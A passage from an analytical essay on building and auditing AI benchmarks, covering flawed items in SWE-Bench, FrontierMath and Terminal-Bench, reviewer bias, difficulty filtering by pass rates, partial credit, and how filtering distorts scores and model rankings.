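The 59.4 percent figure is the flawed share of the 138 audited items, not of the whole benchmark or of the items that models always fail. The 138 include mixed items, some of which o3 may have solved in many of its 64 runs. Nobody audited the other 362 items. If the labels are right, at least 82 of the 500 items, or about 16 percent, are flawed.

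*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) provides some evidence about the remaining items. Two AI models judged all 500 items, reading only each item's description and tests. The method flagged an item if both models thought the tests would reject a reasonable correct solution. On a separate set of known cases, it caught 89 percent of the items with over-strict tests and wrongly flagged 4 percent of the sound ones.

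The two models flagged 117 items, or 23 percent. They flagged 85 percent of the items that none of the 30 best submissions had solved, but only 5 percent of those that at least nine in ten of the submissions had solved. Most of the 362 unaudited items are easier for models, so the unaudited set probably has far fewer flaws of this kind. Aggarwal and Hu didn't look for tests that accept wrong solutions, which would be more common among items that models pass.

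Aggarwal and Hu also checked the flags by running code. They had a model loosen the disputed requirements, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the new behaviour, and 61 percent passed. Because looser tests also let through some wrong patches, they made the model loosen tests on items that neither judge had flagged. There, 29 percent of the failed patches passed, and most of those inspected were incomplete. The flags clearly identify real problems, but not every patch in the 61 percent is correct.

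METR's results conflict with OpenAI's less than they seem to. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. With so few issues, the true rate could be as high as 19 percent. METR also sampled ordinary failures, while OpenAI selected the items that a strong model had failed to solve. The maintainers counted a patch as valid only if they would merge it, so they would have rejected a working solution in untidy code.

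### When engineers and agents reviewed the same items

After its February audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then audited that benchmark and withdrew the recommendation in July. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public items and flagged 286. OpenAI then had two separate groups review the flagged items.

In one review, AI agents inspected the code, ran the tests and studied the models' failures. They made several independent passes, and then a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each item, and disputed or uncertain cases went to further review. The first review classified 200 items as broken and the second 249.

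OpenAI reports that the engineers' review overlapped with the agents' review on 74 percent of the fault categories the agents identified. The engineers gave an item several labels more often than the agents did. The largest difference was in tests that check too little, which the engineers chose as the main fault more than twice as often as the agents did. OpenAI concludes that the agent review was conservative, finding the same broad faults but missing some that the engineers saw.

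The engineers may also have been too strict. None of the 286 items had "not broken" as its most common label, so either the filter was almost never wrong or the engineers expected to find faults. The filter had flagged every item they reviewed, and they probably knew it. OpenAI could have tested this by mixing in 50 unflagged items without telling the engineers. The share they called broken would have roughly indicated their false alarm rate and provided the first evidence about the 445 items that neither group reviewed.

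The engineers formed their first judgement from the description, the tests and the reference solution. The agents could also explore the whole codebase, partly to separate true gaps from details that nearby code would settle. A detail that looks arbitrary without the codebase may be an obvious convention to anyone working in the project.

The two models used by Aggarwal and Hu flagged 258 of the same 731 items, or 35 percent. This is close to the engineers' 34 percent, but partly by coincidence. Aggarwal and Hu counted only tests that reject correct solutions, while the engineers also counted misleading instructions and tests that accept incomplete work, so the two lists must differ on many items.

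### What review catches and pass rates miss

Terminal-Bench 3 kept records of rejected tasks, which makes it possible to compare reviewers' reasons with models' results. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues sorted 555 rejected submissions by the main reason for rejection.

| Main reason for rejection | Mean pass rate |
|---|---|
| Not difficult enough | 64% |
| Poor quality or incorrect metadata | 45% |
| Grader that a cheat could fool | 41% |
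| Broken or inconsistent setup | 18% |
| Ambiguous or incomplete instruction | 17% |
| Grader tied to one solution, or task too hard | 10% |

Pass rates separate the tasks reviewers called too easy from the rest fairly well, but this result is partly circular. Terminal-Bench's reviewers could see how often agents passed, and a high pass rate is itself a reason to call a task too easy.

The middle of the table is more of a problem for a builder who relies on pass rates. The average task with a cheatable grader falls well within the 20 to 80 percent range that a builder might reasonably choose to keep. A rule that favours low pass rates would instead favour tasks with ambiguous instructions or broken setups.

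Agents had attempted 349 of the rejected tasks. They passed more than half their runs on only about 31 percent of these tasks, and at most a fifth of their runs on about 42 percent. Many of the rejected tasks would therefore have made the benchmark look harder if kept.

These figures are approximate. A language model read each review discussion once and assigned a single reason, even when a task had several problems. Some submissions were closed only as duplicates or for procedural reasons. The averages also don't show the spread within each group, so some ambiguous tasks may have had high pass rates.

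*Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can turn code and documents into reusable instructions for agents. An automatic filter sent a task back for revision if a strong model solved it too often, either from general knowledge or with the source documents. It also sent back tasks that could not be solved even with a specially prepared set of instructions. People then inspected 678 candidates and accepted 187, or 28 percent. Common faults included leaked answers, missing descriptions of the output and tests that covered only ordinary inputs. The filter can miss these faults because a model can still have a moderate pass rate on a task that has them.

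### What reviewers should see before they judge

A reviewer may keep looking until something seems wrong if they know that every model failed an item, or stop too early if they know that every model passed. For SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI therefore had its engineers form their own view before they looked at the filter's analysis or the record of a model's attempt.

Some faults are very hard to spot without the model runs. One SWE-Bench Pro item asks for code that formats a table of contents, and its examples begin with one space, but the hidden tests expect two. A reviewer comparing the examples with the tests could easily overlook the difference, but the output of one failed run would show it immediately.

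Bercovich recommends running agents in batches of five and looking for what their failures have in common, such as the same wrong answer. The task's author should also have said in advance what makes the task hard. If every run fails on something else, the task is hard for the wrong reason, even if nothing in it is technically broken. For example, if the duration item is meant to be hard because of mixed units, but every agent fails on the error for "abc", the failures provide no evidence about how well agents handle mixed units.

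Bercovich also describes a test for graders that accept only the author's approach. The builder temporarily tells the agent which method to use and adds hints. If the agent then passes, the grader is fair to anyone who chooses that method, and the difficulty was in finding it. If a well-guided agent still fails, the grader needs closer inspection. The test doesn't show whether the grader accepts other methods, so it works best when the builder also grades solutions that use a different one.

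The reference solution can also bias a reviewer. In 2024, OpenAI's reviewers opened the original code change, including its solution, before they rated how clear the issue was. Someone who has just read code that raises an error for "abc" may find that behaviour obvious and forget that the instruction doesn't ask for it.

Aggarwal and Hu tested how seeing the reference solution affected their two AI judges. It raised the judges' agreement with each other from 0.78 to 0.87 on a standard measure, but their accuracy on 138 known cases changed no more than it might between two identical runs. People may react differently, but the result suggests that reviewers can become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

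A sensible order is for the reviewer to read the instruction and the environment, write a short note on what a correct solution must do, and then read the tests, the reference solution, and finally the runs. If the reviewer records a verdict before and after reading the runs, the builder can see how often the runs changed it. For a large set, the builder can save money by having reviewers follow the full sequence only for suspect items and a random sample of the others.

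Automated reviewers can help with the first reading. Oliva and colleagues built a tool that labels 1,000 items for about $5, and they estimate that human labeling would cost $100,000. But on a sample of 110 items, the tool matched the human majority on whether tests were adequate only 68.5 percent of the time. Bercovich mentions an AI judge that called an instruction incomplete because a test assumed a person was under three metres tall. Such objections waste time, but a person can dismiss them quickly. Flaws that an automated reviewer misses do more harm, because people may never look at those items again.

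### Rating an item and solving it

All the reviewers so far predicted whether someone else could solve an item. A more direct check is to give a qualified person the instruction and environment, without the solution or the tests, and grade what they produce. If they pass, the item is feasible, and the grader accepts at least one solution that its author didn't write. Dan and colleagues required such a pass for every instruction they revised in SWE-Bench Pro.

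For short items, solving may take little longer than rating. Oliva and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's 2024 review took about 2,265 hours, or 80 minutes per item for all three reviewers combined. The reviewers estimated that 91 percent of the published items would take under an hour to solve. That estimate assumes an engineer who knows the codebase and can find the solution, so the actual time would be longer. OpenAI expected a typical engineer to fail some of the items.

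A failed attempt proves much less than a successful one because the solver may have lacked the skill or the time. Someone still has to read the work to find out why the grader rejected it. A single pass also doesn't show that the grader accepts every correct solution. If the tests reject 30 percent of correct solutions, a capable solver still has a 70 percent chance of passing. With three independent correct solutions, there is a 66 percent chance that the tests will reject at least one.

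Raters can find problems that a solver happens to avoid. Four of the supposedly sound items that Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged did depend on arbitrary choices, such as the order of a list or the exact wording of an error message. At least nine in ten of the best submissions passed them anyway, because agents usually made the same choices as the original developer. A human solver would probably have passed too. Whether such an item counts as flawed depends on how much the benchmark's builder cares about the few solvers who choose differently.

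Terminal-Bench's builders once assigned reviewers at random. According to Bercovich, these reviewers were good at tidying a submission but could leave a bad underlying idea in place. He now recommends reviewers who could solve the task themselves and have also written one. Subject experts are good at spotting errors, but many have little experience of the different routes an agent might take or the ways it might cheat. This kind of review is slow, and some tasks have taken an author and a reviewer well over 40 hours.

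### When a task would take a person weeks

Paying a solver for three weeks of work on one item would cost about $12,000 at $100 an hour, roughly the rate implied by Oliva and colleagues' estimates. Few benchmark builders could afford that for hundreds of items, and a failed attempt would cost just as much but reveal little about the item.

One alternative is to start from work people have already finished. In *ProgramBench*, released by Meta in May 2026, an agent receives documentation and a working program that it can run but not read, and must write new code that behaves the same way. The 200 programs range from small utilities to large projects such as the database SQLite. *ProgramBench Vetted*, a revised set of 50 tasks from the AI data company Vetto, explains that each of ProgramBench's tests had to pass on the original program and fail on a dummy.

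In ProgramBench, the original program takes the place of a human solution, but it shows only that one program can pass all the tests. Its developers had the source code and decided how it should behave, while an agent has to discover that behaviour from the outside, within six hours and a thousand steps. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a critical post about the benchmark, argues that the tasks can't be done as set because an AI system generated the tests and the agent never sees them.

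The scoring rule makes this objection more serious, because an agent must pass every test to solve a task. If a program has 1,000 tests and each has a 0.1 percent chance of checking something no reasonable investigation would reveal, the chance that all 1,000 are fair is only 37 percent. A builder could reduce the problem by having someone read the documentation or run the program to find evidence of each tested behaviour, which is far less work than rebuilding the program.

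A builder can also divide a long item into stages and have a different person solve each one, starting from the reference version of the previous stage. Three weeks of work then becomes perhaps ten shorter attempts, and a failure shows which stage has the problem. But passing every stage doesn't prove the whole item is feasible, because the combined instruction may leave out a step that the grader checks, as in 18 of the chains in *APIFlow-Bench*. At least one person should therefore compare the complete instruction with the complete grader.

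For some items, reviewers may have to rely on a detailed argument that the accepted answer follows from the instruction. Bercovich expects item authors to be able to give every step of that argument, at the level of detail usual in their field. The reference solution should also find its information the way an agent would. If the task is to diagnose a faulty server, the solution should run commands that reveal the fault before repairing it. A solution that goes straight to the repair may depend on something only its author knew.

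AI assistance can make full attempts by human reviewers practical again. A specialist working with a frontier model might finish three weeks of work in a few days, and a pass would still show that the item is feasible and that the grader accepts an independent solution. Apart from the specialist's expertise, the specialist and the model must have only the materials that the tested models will have. The model may remember the original solution, so this works best with items that have never been public.

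The record of what the person and the model each did is also useful. If the person supplied one missing fact and the model then finished alone, the instruction probably has a gap. If the person had to notice halfway through that the design was wrong and change it, the item is feasible and tests something the model couldn't do by itself.

When such a pair fails to solve an item, the builder should publish it separately rather than delete it, with a note that nobody has yet shown it can be solved, and move it into the main set when someone does. Deleting these items would limit the benchmark to what people can do with today's models, and the remaining items would soon be too easy for the next models.

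## How filtering changes a benchmark's difficulty

Reviewers judge items one at a time, but a benchmark's score depends on the whole set. When a builder drops some items because a model passed them and others because it failed them, the set's average difficulty changes, even if the remaining items are unedited.

### Which items give mixed results

For k independent runs at a true pass rate of p, any result other than all passes or all failures is mixed, so

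P(mixed) = 1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k.

If a filter drops items that the model solves in every run or in none, an item is most likely to survive when the model's pass rate on it is 50 percent. Its chance of surviving falls to zero as the pass rate approaches 0 or 100 percent. The chance is symmetrical around 50 percent, so an item that the model solves 5 percent of the time is as likely to survive as one that it solves 95 percent of the time.

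| True pass rate | 3 runs | 8 runs | 32 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 3% | 8% | 28% |
| 5% or 95% | 14% | 34% | 81% |
| 10% or 90% | 27% | 57% | 97% |
| 20% or 80% | 48% | 83% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 75% | 99% | Almost 100% |

If a builder runs each item eight times and keeps only those with at least one pass and one failure, most items with pass rates between 20 and 80 percent stay in, and most of those below 5 percent or above 95 percent are dropped. At very low pass rates, an item's chance of being kept is roughly its pass rate times the number of runs. Filtering with 32 runs therefore keeps a wider range of difficulty than filtering with three.

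### An example with 1,000 items

Suppose a pool has 1,000 items. The filter model has a true pass rate of 95 percent on 300 easy items, 50 percent on 300 medium items and 5 percent on 300 hard items. The remaining 100 items are broken, and no run passes them. The model's expected score on the whole pool is (285 + 150 + 15) / 1,000, or 45 percent.

The builder runs the model eight times on every item. On average, about 199 easy items and one medium item pass every run. About 199 hard items, one medium item and all 100 broken items fail every run. The same model, run again on what the builder keeps, has these expected scores:

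| What the builder drops | Items kept | Broken items kept | Expected score on fresh runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 100 | 45% |
| All-pass items | 800 | 100 | 33% |
| All-pass items and the broken items | 700 | 0 | 37% |
| All-pass items and every all-fail item | 500 | 0 | 50% |

Dropping the all-pass items lowers the score by 12 points, although the model is the same. It also raises the share of broken items from 10 to 12.5 percent, so no model can score above 87.5 percent on the filtered set. A benchmark's headroom is the gap between the best current score and the highest possible score. Here it is about 55 points, not the 67 a reader would assume from a score of 33 percent.

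The 37 percent in the third row holds only if reviewers find every broken item and reject no sound ones. The last rule needs no reviewers, and its 50 percent happens to match the model's score on all 900 sound items, but it discards two-thirds of the hard items to get rid of the broken ones. Suppose the next model solves 99 percent of the easy items, 90 percent of the medium and 50 percent of the hard. It would score 74 percent on the 700 reviewed items and 84 percent on the 500 mixed ones, so the mixed set would leave less room to measure improvement in the model after that.

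Dropping all-pass items after fewer runs produces a harder benchmark from the same pool. If the builder drops them after three runs, the expected score falls to 27 percent, because the model passes more of the easy items on all three, along with about 38 medium ones. After 32 runs, the expected score is 42 percent.

### Why the filter model's score changes when it runs again

The scores in the example are for fresh runs. The model passed 31 percent of its attempts at the 800 kept items in the eight filtering runs, compared with 33 percent in fresh runs. The difference comes mainly from the 101 easy items that stayed in because the model happened to fail them at least once. Their average pass rate was 85 percent in the filtering runs and returns to 95 percent in fresh runs. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of a group chosen for unusually low results to do better the next time,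 even if nothing about it has changed.

The effect is larger with fewer runs. With three runs, the model's score rises from 22 percent in the filtering runs to 27 percent in new ones. If the builder runs the model once and keeps only the items it fails, the model necessarily scores zero on those items in that run, but it will score about 19 percent on the next. Anyone who mistook the zero for the model's real score would think the model had improved. Regression to the mean probably also helps explain why OmniStepBench's filter model scored so well on the tasks left after filtering.

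When the builder also drops items that the model failed in every run, the pass rate on the surviving hard items will fall from about 15 percent in the filtering runs to 5 percent in new ones. This fall cancels out the rise on the easy items only because the pool in this example is symmetrical. With a real pool, the builder has to rerun the filter model on the finished set to learn its score, and should publish that score instead of the one from the filtering runs.

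### How three builders selected hard tasks

Three benchmarks from 2026 select for difficulty in different ways. All three come from Mercor, a company that recruits experts to write and check tasks for AI models, so they may not be typical of the field.

About 400 tasks passed the automated checks for OWE-Bench, and 26 made it into the benchmark. Cole and colleagues write that its low scores are "partly a consequence of benchmark construction", because they rejected any task on which a frontier agent came two-thirds of the way to the ceiling. That rule can't explain every rejection, since tasks also needed approval from three human reviewers. The four models that the team used to set the difficulty later averaged between 29 and 44 percent on the finished set, well below the two-thirds limit, so most of the accepted tasks were probably much harder than the rule required. The team had also run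 the closest public tools on tasks where any existed, and none got more than about a quarter of the way to the ceiling.

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) started with 599 accounting tasks on which frontier models scored too high to leave much room for improvement. Each task belongs to a "world", a simulated company with its own accounts and files. The team kept the 16 tasks in each world with the lowest average scores across three models, then ranked the worlds by those averages. The 160 tasks from the ten hardest worlds became the benchmark, and ten tasks from the eleventh became a public practice set.

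This procedure selects for difficulty twice, and luck affects the choice of tasks more than the choice of worlds. A world's average draws on 16 tasks, three models and three runs each, so a few unlucky runs hardly change it. The choice of the 16 hardest tasks within a world depends on far fewer runs per task, so some of those tasks will prove easier when the models repeat them. The practice set is easier than the benchmark by design. Eight of nine models scored higher on it, and Claude Fable 5 scored 67.9 percent on it and 56.4 percent on the benchmark, although the practice set's ten tasks are too few for a precise comparison.

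On 93 of the 160 tasks, no model produced a full solution in any of its eight runs. Faulty tasks probably explain only a minority of these failures. Independent experts who had never seen the tasks solved 20 of them from scratch, and their answers conflicted with the reference answer on one. One fault in 20 gives a 95 percent upper bound of 22 percent on the fault rate, and even at that rate, faults would account for well under half of the unsolved tasks.

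In *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), an agent spends a simulated day in an office job, with language models playing its colleagues. Coding agents generated 3,354 candidate tasks. An automatic filter for quality, diversity and difficulty left 510, and researchers accepted 100 of these after revisions. At least one of the four filter models had failed each accepted task at least once, and on 46 of the tasks, each of the four had failed at least once.

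That condition is lenient. The team ran each candidate an average of 17 times during production, for 57,211 runs in total, and a model that passes a task 95 percent of the time has a 58 percent chance of failing at least one of 17 runs. The automatic filter and the researchers' choices probably did more to make the set hard. A failure at this stage also didn't mean that the task was infeasible, since 99 of the 100 tasks have now been passed at least once by some model.

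### Difficulty depends on the model, the setup and the date

An item that is hard for the filter model may be easy for another model. Barres and colleagues attributed 24 percent of the variation in pass rates on their tasks to how hard each task was for models in general, and 18 percent to how strong each model was. The largest share, 37 percent, came from particular models doing unusually well or badly on particular tasks, and the remaining 21 percent was noise between runs. After correcting for that noise, Barres and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.37 between two models' pass rates across tasks.

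Filtering itself may have lowered that correlation. In an unfiltered pool, models get similar results on the many tasks that are easy for all of them, and removing those leaves the tasks on which their results are more likely to differ. In an older analysis of FrontierMath, a set of expert-written mathematics problems, however, models solved many of the same problems. Of the 165 problems that any model had solved by October 2025, 140 had been solved in at least two of six separate collections of runs.

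Difficulty also depends on the spending limit for each task. When Benchek and colleagues raised the limit from $1 to $50, Claude Fable 5's score rose from 11.8 to 55.2 percent. Muse Spark 1.1, a cheaper model from Meta, gained less than five points because $1 was already enough for most of the tasks it could complete. A builder who filtered with Claude Fable 5 at the lower limit would have kept many tasks that the model failed only because the budget ran out.

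A similar problem could arise in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 100 coding tasks written by practising engineers. The engineers tried out each task with five runs of Claude Opus 5, limited to 100 steps, while the final evaluation allowed 1,000. A later model, Claude Opus 5.5, took at least 128 steps in about three-quarters of its runs in the final evaluation. If Opus 5 needed a similar number of steps, many of its trial runs would have ended before it finished, and five failures would have been weak evidence that a task was difficult under the 1,000-step limit. This may not have affected the published set, because the team selected the final tasks against newer models.

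Time limits have the same effect. On five OWE-Bench tasks, two of the models gained an average of ten points when Cole and colleagues gave them the full time limit instead of half. The harness, which is the agent software around the model, has a less consistent effect. On the accounting tasks, scores rose by only 1.2 points on average when Benchek and colleagues replaced a simple harness with one built for accounting work. However, Grok 4.5 gained 7.5 points, and the change in how DeepSeek V4 Pro called its tools in ProgAgent had a much larger effect.

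The date of filtering matters because models improve quickly. On the same 100 office tasks, GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, passes 20.3 percent of single runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, passes 68.2 percent. Builders who call a benchmark hard should report the filter models, the harness, the limits and the month of filtering. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether later gains come from better models or from a more generous setup.

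### How much of FrontierMath's difficulty was error

Errors in the items can also make a benchmark look hard. Most answers in FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, are large integers or complicated expressions, so a model has almost no chance of guessing them. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem. Even so, an early description by Epoch AI put the error rate at about one problem in 20, based on second reviews of a random sample.

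In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* estimated how many problems models could solve with unlimited attempts. GPT-5 solved 29 percent in a single run and 46 percent at least once in 32 runs. Each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before, so its total seemed likely to level off below 50 percent. Several models together had solved 57 percent across all recorded runs.

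From these figures, the article estimated that the share of problems solved through repeated runs of all the models would level off at about 70 percent. It attributed up to 10 percentage points of the remaining 30 to errors and concluded that about 20 percent of the problems were probably beyond current models. As a check, GPT-5 attempted each of ten problems that no run had solved another 100 times and failed every time.

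The estimate of errors was far too low. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then checked the results. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the version released on June 12 corrected 135 problems and removed 12. These 147 problems made up 42 percent of the original 350.

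If a third of the problems were impossible to answer as graded, benchmark errors alone could account for the 30 percent that had seemed too hard for the models. They may not account for all of it, because models may have solved some of the faulty problems. The 100 extra attempts couldn't distinguish hard problems from faulty ones, since a wrong answer key would also make every attempt fail.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model's score rose on the corrected version of the benchmark, while the rankings stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 reached 87 percent on the three lower tiers and 88 percent on Tier 4, the research-level problems. A third of the problems in the original version were unanswerable, so no model could have scored above 67 percent on it, and much of its apparent headroom did not exist.

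The early second reviews probably missed so many errors because the problems were hard for people too. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Reviewers under time pressure may have checked that the author's argument looked reasonable without re-solving the problem. As a builder makes a set harder, each item takes longer to verify, and a low error rate from a quick review becomes weaker evidence that the items are correct.

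### The token cost of a success

Pass rates can't rank items when the rates are all near zero or all near 100 percent, so some researchers also measure how much work a model needs to succeed. For each of the 346 Terminal-Bench 3 tasks with at least one ordinary pass, Lue Chee Lip and colleagues found the passing run with the fewest output tokens, the units of text that a model produces. They compared 217 tasks that agents rarely passed with 129 they passed more often, after excluding tasks with known faults in the reference solution or the grader.

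The shortest successful run for each task had a median length of 24,829 tokens for the rarely passed tasks and 12,388 for the others. This length separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.750 (95 percent interval 0.700 to 0.801), meaning that a random rarely passed task has a 75 percent chance of having a higher value than a random task from the other group. An AUC of 0.5 would be no better than chance.

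The measure probably exaggerates the difference because it uses only the cheapest successful run on each task. If agents passed one task 30 times and another twice, the first task's figure would be the lowest of 30 costs and the second's would be the lowest of two. The first would usually be lower even if a typical success cost the same on both tasks. Comparing the median successful run, or the same number of successes from each task, would reduce this bias.

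Token counts also vary with how a model tends to work. Median step counts in the ExpertCrowd-SWE evaluation ranged from 33 to 166 across models, and the model with the lowest, GPT-6 Astra, came second overall. Within each model, the number of steps was almost unrelated to the score. But on the accounting tasks, Benchek and colleagues found that models at a given spending limit tended to score lower on the tasks where they spent more, probably because hard tasks used more tokens and models still did poorly on them. Token cost is therefore most useful for comparing items attempted by the same model under the same limits.

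### Partial credit

Partial credit can show differences between items that no model fully solves. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, each task's grader uses criteria whose weights add up to 1. If a change lacks something essential, the grader caps its score below full marks. On some tasks, a change scores zero if it violates a basic condition, for example by altering the project's own tests.

The duration item could work the same way. A builder might give a quarter of the credit for each of the four tests of new behaviour and require both tests of old behaviour to pass. Giving equal credit for all six would be a mistake, because the untouched file already passes the two tests of old behaviour and would score 33 percent. Vrdoljak and colleagues prevent such unearned credit by requiring every criterion to fail on the untouched project.

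Four of the seven models would score between 1 and 4 percent under pass/fail grading, but they score between 32 and 40 percent with partial credit. Partial credit also produces far fewer all-fail results. The published counts cover 699 pairs of a model and a task. The model never got full credit in five runs in 564 of those pairs (81 percent), but it scored zero every time in only 14.

The grading method makes the same work look much easier or harder. On APEX-Accounting, Claude Fable 5 met 56.4 percent of the criteria but met every criterion in only 9.5 percent of its runs. An accountant who will correct the model's work may care more about the share of criteria met, while one who plans to file it unchecked needs to know how often the model gets everything right.

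Tasks graded with partial credit still need review. On the hardest ExpertCrowd-SWE task, all seven models scored between 2.3 and 2.7 percent, which suggests that they all met one small criterion and failed nearly everything else. The task may be very hard, or its other criteria may depend on something the instruction leaves unclear. A reviewer would have to read the runs to find out.

### Human time and human success

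The time a person needs to solve an item is a steadier measure of difficulty than a model's pass rate, because it doesn't change when a new model comes out. But it depends on the person, and benchmark builders often estimate it without timing anyone, as OpenAI's reviewers did for SWE-bench Verified.

How hard a problem is for people can also be a poor guide to how hard it is for models. In October 2025, models solved more of FrontierMath's lower-tier problems than its higher-tier ones, as intended. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 did about equally well on the research-level problems in Tier 4 and the rest. Tier 4 has only 41 private problems, so a small difference could still exist, but the much greater effort those problems demand from people no longer had a clear effect on the model's score.

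Barres and colleagues asked professionals to do some of the same simulated workdays as the models, with an AI assistant. The professionals met 58 percent of the checks on the tasks that models passed least often, 57 percent on the middle group, and 62 percent on the tasks models usually passed. By this measure, people found the three groups about equally hard.

The share of workdays on which people met every check rose more clearly, from 9 to 22 to 30 percent, but each group had only about 30 workdays. Some of the rise may also come from the assistant doing poorly on the same tasks as the models, since it was built on GPT-6 Astra, one of the models used to select the tasks. Testing people working alone would give a cleaner comparison, but the study did this only on eight other tasks, most of which models usually fail.

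## How filtering changes comparisons between models

Most people read a benchmark to learn which of two models is better, and filtering can change that answer as well as the scores. Lower scores do no harm if every model's score falls by about the same amount.

### Items that can't change the order

Suppose models A and B each attempt 100 items once. Both pass 60 of them and both fail 20. Of the other 20, A alone passes 12 and B alone passes 8, so A scores 72 percent and B scores 68. If the builder drops the 80 items on which the two models had the same result, A scores 60 percent and B scores 40. The gap grows from 4 points to 20, although A still passes just four more items than B.

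If A alone passes b items and B alone passes c, then on a benchmark of n items

gap = (b − c) / n.

Dropping an item that both models pass, or that both fail, reduces the total number of items but doesn't change how many each model passes that the other fails. Any gap between their pass rates therefore widens, and their ranking can't change. The same is true for a larger group of models if the builder drops only items that all of them pass or all of them fail.

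This is a good argument for dropping extremes, but widening the gap this way doesn't strengthen the evidence for a difference between the models. McNemar's test, the usual test for two models on the same items, uses only the items on which they differ. If b and c are the numbers of items that only one model or only the other gets right, they must differ by more than roughly 1.96 × √(b + c) to be significant at the 5 percent level. For A and B, that is about 8.8 items, and they differ by only 4. Dropping items on which the models agree changes neither number, so A's lead is as doubtful as before.

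*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the top ten submissions on the public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified. All ten solved the same 285 of the 500 tasks and none solved another 51, so only the remaining 164 can affect their order. The top two each solved 396 tasks and had different results on only 36.

The researchers then rescored the top thirty submissions on the 209 tasks that some but not all of the top twenty had solved. The gap between first and thirtieth place grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but McNemar's test found no significant difference between any of the 29 neighbouring pairs, before or after filtering. Liu and colleagues recommend retiring shared items to save money, but warn benchmark builders not to present the wider spread as more precise measurement. They estimate that distinguishing the models in the leading pairs would take about 26,000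 tasks of the same kind. About 900 would be enough if one model solved 60% of the tasks on which the two differed.

### Items that are extreme only for the filter model

Three neighbouring pairs swapped places in that exercise. The top twenty submissions all had the same result on each dropped task, so no two of them could have swapped with each other. Each swap must have involved at least one of the ten lower submissions, whose results weren't used to choose the tasks and could differ on the dropped ones.

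The distortion can be much larger when items are filtered using one model's results. Suppose the filter model, F, and another model, G, attempt 100 items, and their results never vary between runs. Both pass 40, only F passes 20, only G passes 15, and both fail 25. F scores 60 percent and G scores 55 percent. The builder then drops every item that F passes. On the remaining 40 items, F scores zero and G scores 37.5 percent, because the filter removed all 20 items that only F passed and kept all 15 that only G passed. Running F again would not reduce this distortion, since its results would be the same.

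A builder who also drops the items that F always fails will remove G's 15 wins too. With real models, this leaves the items that F sometimes passes and sometimes fails, and those items may favour either model.

Items that no longer separate the strongest models can still be useful for comparing others. Liu and colleagues used all 134 submissions on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard to measure how sharply each task separates weaker submissions from stronger ones. On average, the tasks on which the top ten all had the same result separated the 134 submissions more sharply than the tasks on which the top ten differed.

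Filtering with one model can also leave in items that another model can answer by a shortcut. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, studied 11,990 multiple-choice items from Ukraine's examination for judges and tried to remove those that a model can answer without seeing the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered each item eight times, seeing only the four options in random order, and Ovcharov dropped the items it got right five or more times. On the remaining 8,128 items, Haiku scored 20.4 percent without the question, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5 percent.

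The filter found a real fault in the items it rejected, because nearly all the other models tested also did well on them without seeing the question. But four of the 18 models not used in the filtering still did clearly better than guessing on the accepted items, even without the question. Comparing GPT-5.6 with Haiku on this set would therefore favor GPT-5.6, which could still use a shortcut that the filter had removed for Haiku.

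### Early evidence from adversarial filtering

Phang and colleagues measured this bias in 2021. They filtered test sets for four language tasks with AFLite, using each of 18 models in turn as the filter, and ranked all 18 on every filtered set. Stronger filter models generally produced sets that were harder for all the models, but their ranking changed between sets. When the filter and the tested model came from the same pretrained model, nearly every tested model fell several places in the ranking, and none rose.

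Some of the reordering was probably noise. On MNLI, a test of logical inference with three possible answers, most models scored between 80 and 90 percent before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, no model scored above 45 percent. When scores are that close to chance, a handful of items can change the order. But noise would move a model up about as often as down, so it doesn't explain why models repeatedly dropped in the rankings on sets filtered with related models.

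The same thing happened when people wrote new items to fool a model. In the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, the writers tried to fool RoBERTa-Large, and it scored well below chance on both rounds.

### How one vote on a panel works

Filtering with a panel bases the selection on several models. Li (November 2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, works out how counting a model's own result in the filter affects its score. Suppose four models, A, B, C and D, each attempt every item once, and the builder keeps an item only if fewer than half of them pass it, which means at most one.

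| How many of B, C and D pass | If A fails | If A passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Keep | Keep |
| One | Keep | Drop |
| Two or three | Drop | Drop |

A's vote matters only in the middle row, where the other three have already brought the item to the threshold. In that row, the filter keeps only the items that A fails.

Suppose a pool has 100 items. On 30 of them, the other three models all fail, and A passes 6. On another 20, exactly one of the other three passes, and A passes 10. The panel drops the remaining 50 whether or not A passes them. It keeps the first 30 items and the 10 from the next group that A failed, so A scores 6 out of 40, or 15 percent.

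Now suppose an outside model, U, replaces A on the panel. U also passes 10 of the 20 threshold items, but it passes 6 that A failed and fails 6 that A passed. The new panel still keeps 40 items, but 6 that A passed have replaced 6 that it failed. A now scores 12 out of 40, or 30 percent.

Replacing A with any other model can only take out items that A failed and bring in items that A passed. A's own vote can therefore lower its score or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. In general, let e be the number of items that leave when U replaces A, and l the number that come in. If n is the number of items kept with A's vote, s is A's score on them, and s′ is A's score on the items kept with U's vote, then

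s′ − s = (e × s′ + l × (1 − s′)) / n.

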